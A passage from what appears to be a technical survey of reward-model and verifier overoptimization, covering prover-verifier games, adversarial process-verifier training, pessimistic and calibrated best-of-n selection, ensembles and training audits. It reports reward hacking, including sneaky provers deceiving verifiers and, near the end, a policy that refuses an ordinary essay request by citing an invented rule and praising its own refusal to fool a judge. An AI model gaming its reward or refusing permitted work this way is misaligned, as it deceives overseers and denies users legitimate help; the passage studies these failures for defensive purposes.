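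If the helpful and sneaky provers write in different styles, a verifier retrained on their solutions can also learn to recognize the style instead of checking the mathematics. A very small model could tell the two provers' solutions apart almost perfectly after the first round, but did no better than chance by the last. When the reward put matching the prover's role (correct solutions for the helpful prover, incorrect ones for the sneaky prover) ahead of persuasiveness, the two provers remained easy to distinguish, and the verifier did not become steadily more robust. A verifier in an ordinary retraining loop could also learn to rely on a superficial feature if most of the newly labeled wrong solutions share it.

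The final helpful prover was less accurate than one trained only for correct answers, but its solutions were easier to check, even for people who had 45 seconds per solution.

### Adversarial training for process verifiers

In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) apply a similar idea to single steps. A generator is trained to alter a correct step from a solution so that the step becomes wrong but the process verifier still accepts it. The generator earns +1 if it succeeds, 0 if the step is wrong but the verifier rejects it, and −1 if the step is still correct. The verifier earns +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

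The generator and verifier are both 8-billion-parameter Llama models, trained alternately for five updates each. The verifier is therefore trained on new errors much sooner than in Kirchner and colleagues' rounds. To prevent forgetting, half of its training data consists of errors from current and past generators, and the other half consists of original correct steps.

The method needs no human step labels, but it depends on a program that compares each altered step with the original, including its numbers and the order of its operations. The generator can exploit this program too. If the generator rewords a correct step and the program marks the result as wrong, the generator receives +1 whenever the verifier rightly accepts the step, and the verifier learns to reject correct steps.

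Juneja and colleagues used the verifier to guide four larger models on five benchmarks and reported an average gain of 3.4 points over the strongest comparison verifier, but a simple average of their benchmark scores gives a gain of about 2.3 points. In reinforcement learning, a 12-billion-parameter policy reached 86.8 percent accuracy on MATH problems with their verifier, compared with 83.0 percent with the comparison verifier and 80.0 percent with answer checks. These are final scores, so they don't show whether accuracy had peaked earlier.

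The trained verifier still repeatedly accepted solutions that applied a theorem where its conditions did not hold, such as using the alternating series test on a series that doesn't alternate. The researchers suspect that it missed these errors because the generator seldom produced them. Using a larger generator improved results more than using a larger verifier, which fits this explanation.

### Past provers and future ones

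Rising accuracy on earlier provers' solutions shows that the verifier has learned to catch the errors those provers found. It is much weaker evidence that the verifier will judge the next prover's solutions accurately, because that prover will train against the errors the verifier still misses.

Suppose a verifier has ten blind spots. In each round, the prover finds one, and retraining removes it without creating another. After each retraining, the verifier catches every exploit found so far, but the prover still succeeds in all ten rounds. The verifier's accuracy on past solutions is perfect whether it has nine blind spots left or none.

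The effort the next prover needs to fool the verifier is more informative than the verifier's accuracy on old solutions. If a prover is equally likely to find each remaining blind spot at any step, finding the first of ten takes a tenth as long on average as finding the only one left. The growing number of steps that Kirchner and colleagues' attackers needed is therefore evidence of progress. A developer can also test each verifier on the next prover's solutions before adding them to the training data.

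Even these tests cover only provers similar to the ones used. An attacker that fails within 8,000 steps might succeed with more training, a different reward or a stronger starting model. Kirchner and colleagues describe their attacks as "far from complete" and know of no simple way to test a verifier against every prover of the same kind.

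## Limiting optimization and detecting the gap

A verifier stays fixed between retrainings, and a developer can't retrain it without new labels. The remaining options are to limit how hard the prover optimizes against it, use its scores more cautiously, and measure gold reward often enough to notice when it stops rising.

### Stopping near the peak

Stopping optimization when true performance peaks would avoid overoptimization, but the proxy reward doesn't show when that happens. In the reinforcement learning runs described so far, overoptimization began anywhere from step 25 to about step 450. A KL limit has the same weakness, since Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. A single limit also can't suit every problem, because the peak depends on the problem's difficulty.

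For best-of-n, Khalaf and colleagues estimate the peak with a one-time calibration:

1. Sample solutions from the base policy, and score each with both the verifier and a trusted check.
2. Replace each verifier score with its quantile u, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let g(u) be the average gold reward at that quantile.
3. Best-of-n returns a solution at quantile u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹. Find the n at which the expected gold reward stops rising, which is where

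∫₀¹ g(u) (1 + n ln u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

In the three-class example, g is 1 between the 0.699 and 0.999 quantiles and 0 elsewhere. The equation gives n = 16.5, which agrees with the peak at 16.

The estimate depends on what the calibration sample contains. If the sample has no deceptive solutions, accuracy seems to rise forever. The method also assumes that accuracy has a single peak, which isn't guaranteed.

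The same calibration can tune soft best-of-n, which draws n solutions and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(λr), where r is the verifier's score. Suppose deceptive solutions score 1.0, correct ones 0.9 and ordinary wrong ones 0. With n = 1,000 and λ = 8.7, soft best-of-n picks a correct solution about 99 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for ordinary best-of-n. The samples contain about 300 correct solutions and one deceptive one, and the deceptive one is only 2.4 times as likely to be picked as any single correct one.

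Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 responses to one prompt. They made the proxy equal to the gold reward except among the top-scoring responses, where a higher proxy reward meant a lower gold reward. When these were the top 5 percent, tuned selection had a 10 percent higher gold reward than best-of-n did from about 50 samples onward. Tuning also kept the gold reward at its peak with trained proxies. If a higher proxy reward means a lower gold reward across all responses, the best λ is zero, and selection is random.

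### Ensembles

An ensemble scores each solution with several verifiers. Suppose five verifiers give a correct solution 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 on an unbounded scale, and a wrong one 0, 0, 0, 0 and 6. The wrong solution has the higher mean (1.2 against 1.0) because one verifier greatly overrates it. The correct solution ranks first under two rules that are more cautious, the minimum score (0.8 against 0) and the mean minus half the variance (0.99 against −1.68).

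Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested these rules in a version of Gao and colleagues' experiment. They fine-tuned five proxies from one pretrained model, changing only the random seed. In some runs they flipped 25 percent of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, neither cautious rule led to overoptimization, while the plain mean did when the labels were noisy. The ensembles' final gold reward exceeded the single-proxy average by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent with noisy ones.

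Under PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it over 3,000 steps without a notable loss in performance. With a single proxy, Coste and colleagues needed a penalty of 0.2, which substantially lowered the gold reward.

Ensembles work only if their members make different mistakes. If each of five verifiers has a 10 percent chance of overrating a trick, all five will overrate it in about 1 in 100,000 cases if their errors are independent, but in 1 in 10 if they always make the same mistakes.

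Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, examined how much reward models' errors overlap. They pretrained a language model five times with different seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. All 25 had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data. But on two of the three tasks, models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. Models that shared a pretraining run agreed more often, so an ensemble built from a single run, like that of Coste and colleagues, is less diverse than it could be.

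The extra diversity helped on a summarization task. A larger reward model scored best-of-n summaries higher than those of the unoptimized policy in 85.3 percent of comparisons when a single reward model had chosen them, 87.3 percent when an ensemble from one pretraining run had, and 90 percent when an ensemble from five pretraining runs had.

Even in the more diverse ensembles, members shared errors that reinforcement learning exploited. About 8 percent of the responses in the chatbot preference data were in list format, but after training against an ensemble, about half of the policy's responses were. Training for summary quality doubled the length of summaries. Training for factual consistency made summaries shorter, with fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary makes fewer claims that could contradict the source. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensemble members tend to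 disagree about borderline responses but can all extrapolate in the same wrong way to responses far from their training data.

General-purpose language models used as judges also share errors. In one study that Gupta and Joshi survey, nine frontier judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones.

### Pessimistic selection

In best-of-n, a larger n both improves the chance of sampling a good solution and makes the selection more extreme. The best-of-n analysis by Huang and colleagues includes a method that separates the two effects. It multiplies each solution's probability by

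w = max( 0, (r − τ)/β ),

where r is the verifier's score, β controls how cautious the selection is, and the threshold τ makes w average 1 under the base policy. The factor grows only linearly with the score, whereas under exponential tilting it grows exponentially. To apply it, the system scores N samples to estimate τ, then goes through samples one at a time, accepts each with probability w divided by the largest possible w, and returns the first one it accepts.

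The table applies the method to the three-class example, again with scores of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.

| β | Threshold τ | Correct | Deceptive | Average draws until one is accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.568 | 99.6% | 0.4% | 4 |
| 0.01 | 0.867 | 98.7% | 1.3% | 13 |
| 0.001 | 0.897 | 89.7% | 10.3% | 103 |
| 0.0001 | 0.900 | 0% | 100% | 1,000 |

Once N is large enough to estimate τ and find an acceptable solution, further samples don't change these percentages. But the method still fails if β is too small, because the threshold then excludes the correct solutions.

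The guarantee compares the selected policy with any other policy, such as one that always answers correctly. Let ε be the verifier's root-mean-square error on the base policy's solutions. Let C be the average factor by which the comparison policy has multiplied the probabilities of the solutions it returns, and Ĉ the same average for the selected policy. With unlimited samples, the selected policy maximizes the average score minus (β/2)Ĉ. The argument then has three steps:

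1. By the bound ε√C on a verifier's average error, the verifier underrates the comparison policy by at most ε√C and overrates the selected one by at most ε√Ĉ.
2. Because the selected policy has the highest penalized score, the comparison policy's average score can be higher by at most (β/2)(C − Ĉ).
3. The selected policy's gold reward therefore falls short by at most ε√C + βC/2 + (ε√Ĉ − βĈ/2). The part in parentheses can't exceed ε²/(2β), whatever Ĉ is.

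Setting β = ε/√C limits the shortfall to 2ε√C, which is within a constant factor of the best that any selection method can guarantee. The bound for best-of-n contains the term ε√n, which grows with every added sample. Even with the best n, this bound is about (Cε²)^(1/3). Ignoring constants and logarithms, C = 10 and ε = 0.01 give a bound of 0.10 for best-of-n and 0.03 for pessimistic selection.

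Developers rarely know C or ε for a given problem, so they have to tune β too. The advantage is that the guarantee for a poorly chosen β doesn't get worse as the computing budget grows.

The experimental gains were modest. Huang and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K with 8,192 samples from the small model Phi-3-Mini. With the weakest reward model, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6 percent relative to the base policy, while pessimistic selection left it about the same. With the strongest, accuracy rose by 13.1 percent with best-of-n and 12.4 percent with pessimistic selection. Many differences on other tasks were not statistically significant, even though the researchers used the best β for pessimistic selection and did not tune n for best-of-n.

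They suspect this is because the gold reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct. With such a reward, an ideal policy makes every correct solution more likely by the same factor, and a well-tuned best-of-n is already close to optimal. They expect a larger difference when the gold reward also requires sound reasoning.

### Checking outputs during training

The measures so far need gold labels for tuning. Moya and colleagues prove that records of training against the verifier can't replace them. Suppose two cases have the same verifier, problems and initial policy, but every solution the verifier accepts is correct in one case and some are wrong in the other. The policy gets the same rewards in both cases, so training proceeds identically. Any alarm based only on the training record is therefore equally likely to go off in either case. A developer who notices that the policy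 is answering "{" can see the problem, but only from outside knowledge of what a correct answer looks like.

The same argument applies to limits on how far or how fast the policy changes. These limits may help in practice, but without information about correctness, they can't guarantee fewer accepted errors unless they also suppress correct solutions.

Developers can obtain that information by scoring a sample of the policy's outputs with a trusted check throughout training. The sample must be fairly large. If accuracy drops from 70 to 65 percent between two checkpoints, each tested on 200 new problems, the difference has a standard error of 4.7 points, so the drop could easily be chance. The drop would be twice its standard error with about 700 problems per checkpoint. A sample of 200 also has a 13 percent chance of missing an exploit that appears in 1 percent of outputs. Using the same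 problems at every checkpoint reduces the noise, and checking extra high-scoring solutions increases the chance of finding an exploit early.

Rewording solutions and measuring how much reward they lose can help explain a gap, but this captures only sensitivity to wording. Measuring the exploitation rate with a stronger panel can also help, though the result is only as reliable as the panel.

### Auditing a verifier before training

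Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, tested whether an audit before training can predict the damage. They measured selection error, the probability that a verifier gives the higher score to the worse of two texts, with ties counting as half. Selection error is 0 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. They also measured whether the verifier scores texts too high on average (optimistic) or too low (pessimistic).

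The task was to explain the decisions of programs that allow or block requests based on ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role. Because there are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, the researchers could calculate exactly which features determined each decision. The true reward was the harmonic mean of precision and recall for the features an explanation cites, minus penalties for excessive length or stating the wrong decision. If three features determine a decision and the explanation cites those three plus five others, precision is 3/8, recall is 1, and the reward is 0.55 before penalties.

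One flawed verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, so it did not penalize citing extra features. Its selection error was 0.208. A 4-billion-parameter model trained against it for 150 steps learned to cite more and more features. On 96 test cases, the proxy reward reached 0.940, while the true reward fell from 0.731 before training to 0.667. Two policies trained on the exact reward reached 0.838 and 0.905.

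Selection error alone did not predict the damage, meaning how far the true reward ended below that of policies trained on the exact reward. A verifier that checked only the stated decision had the highest selection error, 0.504, but it gave almost every explanation full marks. In 137 of 150 steps, all the explanations in a group got the same reward, so the policy learned nothing. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore fitted

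damage ≈ k · s · u,

where s is the selection error, u is the share of training steps in which rewards differed within a group, and k depends on the direction of the errors. It was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. The formula explained 92 percent of the variation across 13 runs, but the researchers fitted it after those runs had finished. Estimating u also takes a short trial run.

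The researchers then repeated the experiment with different software, models and training settings. The sufficiency verifier caused some damage in all ten new runs, and optimistic verifiers again did more harm for the same selection error. But the damage was smaller, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096 compared with 0.218 in the original experiment, and the researchers couldn't find out why. For an optimistic verifier with s = 0.2 and u = 0.6, the original fit predicts a loss of 0.22 and the new one 0.07. An audit of this kind may help a developer choose between verifiers, but it can't yet show how much harm one will do.

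It is also uncertain how well the results apply to learned verifiers, since all but one of the verifiers tested were hand-written rules. The exception was a language model judge, tested in a single run. Its initial rewards were about 0.15 too high, but it ranked explanations well, with a selection error of 0.090. The policy trained against it ended with a true reward of 0.865, about the same as the policy trained with the exact reward.

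Whether an audit detects a flaw also depends on the choice of test texts. When the gold reward is either correct or incorrect, the selection error for random solutions is 1 minus the area under the ROC curve. This error is only 0.0014 for the verifier in the three-class example, even though that verifier fails badly at large n. The audit caught the sufficiency verifier's flaw because the researchers had deliberately included explanations that cited too many features. With a learned verifier, a developer may not know which exploits to include.

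### Using audits to correct training

Moya and colleagues use audits during training to change the policy's updates. An audit checks whether a solution that the verifier accepted is actually correct. The obvious correction, making the audited errors less likely, can also make correct solutions less likely because the policy's weights are shared. This happened at first in one of the simulations.

To avoid this, they remove the part of the correction that would change how often the verifier accepts solutions. If g is the direction that most increases acceptance and v the direction that most increases the probability of the audited errors, the correction is

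−λ ( v − (g·v / g·g) g ),

where λ sets its strength. For very small steps, it has no effect on the overall acceptance rate. If the verifier accepts every correct solution, accepted solutions are either correct or errors, so whatever probability the correction takes away from errors goes to correct solutions.

In the digit-replacement task, ordinary GRPO ended with 2.2 percent correct responses. The correction raised this to 97.2 percent when the researchers audited every accepted response, and to 95.2 percent when they audited a random quarter of them.

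These conditions were favorable because errors made up 30 percent of the initial training examples, so audits found plenty of them. Audits would rarely catch an exploit that starts at one solution in 10,000 until it had spread. The guarantee also requires accurate audits that cover the errors the policy makes, and a correction strong enough to outweigh the verifier's reward for those errors. If the verifier rejects some correct solutions, suppressing accepted errors no longer ensures that correctness rises. Having people audit a quarter of all accepted solutions would be expensive.

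### When the gold judge is fooled too

Many of these methods use a stronger model to provide the gold reward. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that a policy can learn to fool the gold-reward model without training against it directly.

Researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce the scores of a gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, which rated responses to general instructions from 0 to 9. They then trained policies against the smaller judges. Policies trained against the judges that gave a score immediately eventually earned nearly the maximum proxy reward while the gold reward fell. Larger judges of this kind delayed the fall and raised the peak gold reward, but even those with 14 billion parameters did not prevent the fall, and neither did a KL penalty.

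Other judges learned from the gold judge's reasoning and wrote out their own before judging. Policies trained against these judges kept improving according to the gold judge, slowly at first and much faster after about 700 to 1,000 steps. A developer looking only at the two reward curves would have seen no sign of overoptimization.

The researchers read the outputs of a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B and found that it had stopped answering. When asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, it refused, citing a rule against writing text. It then added a false marker for the end of the response, a note praising the refusal, and an invented policy that banned exactly this request. The researchers inspected more than 100 outputs, and all of them followed this strategy. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions to target the strategy, but the judge still gave such responses high scores.

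The strategy also worked against GPT-4.1, a judge not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark, the policy scored 89.6 percent with GPT-4.1 as the judge, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2 percent. Policies based on two other models scored lower, so the exploit may depend on the starting model.

Agreement with the gold judge on ordinary responses did not predict these results. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the 14-billion-parameter judge that scored responses without reasoning first reached 87.8, and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached 85.9. Learning from the gold judge's reasoning made the difference. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without it, policies exploited them in ways that the gold judge penalized. One possible explanation is that a verifier trained to imitate the gold judge's reasoning also learns its blind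 spots, so an exploit for one works on the other.

Final-answer accuracy in mathematics remains a safer gold measure because persuasive writing can't change whether an answer matches the key. The risk returns when the gold reward includes the soundness of a proof or derivation and another language model has to judge it. It is then not enough for that model to agree with human experts on the base policy's solutions. People also need to check solutions from late in training.
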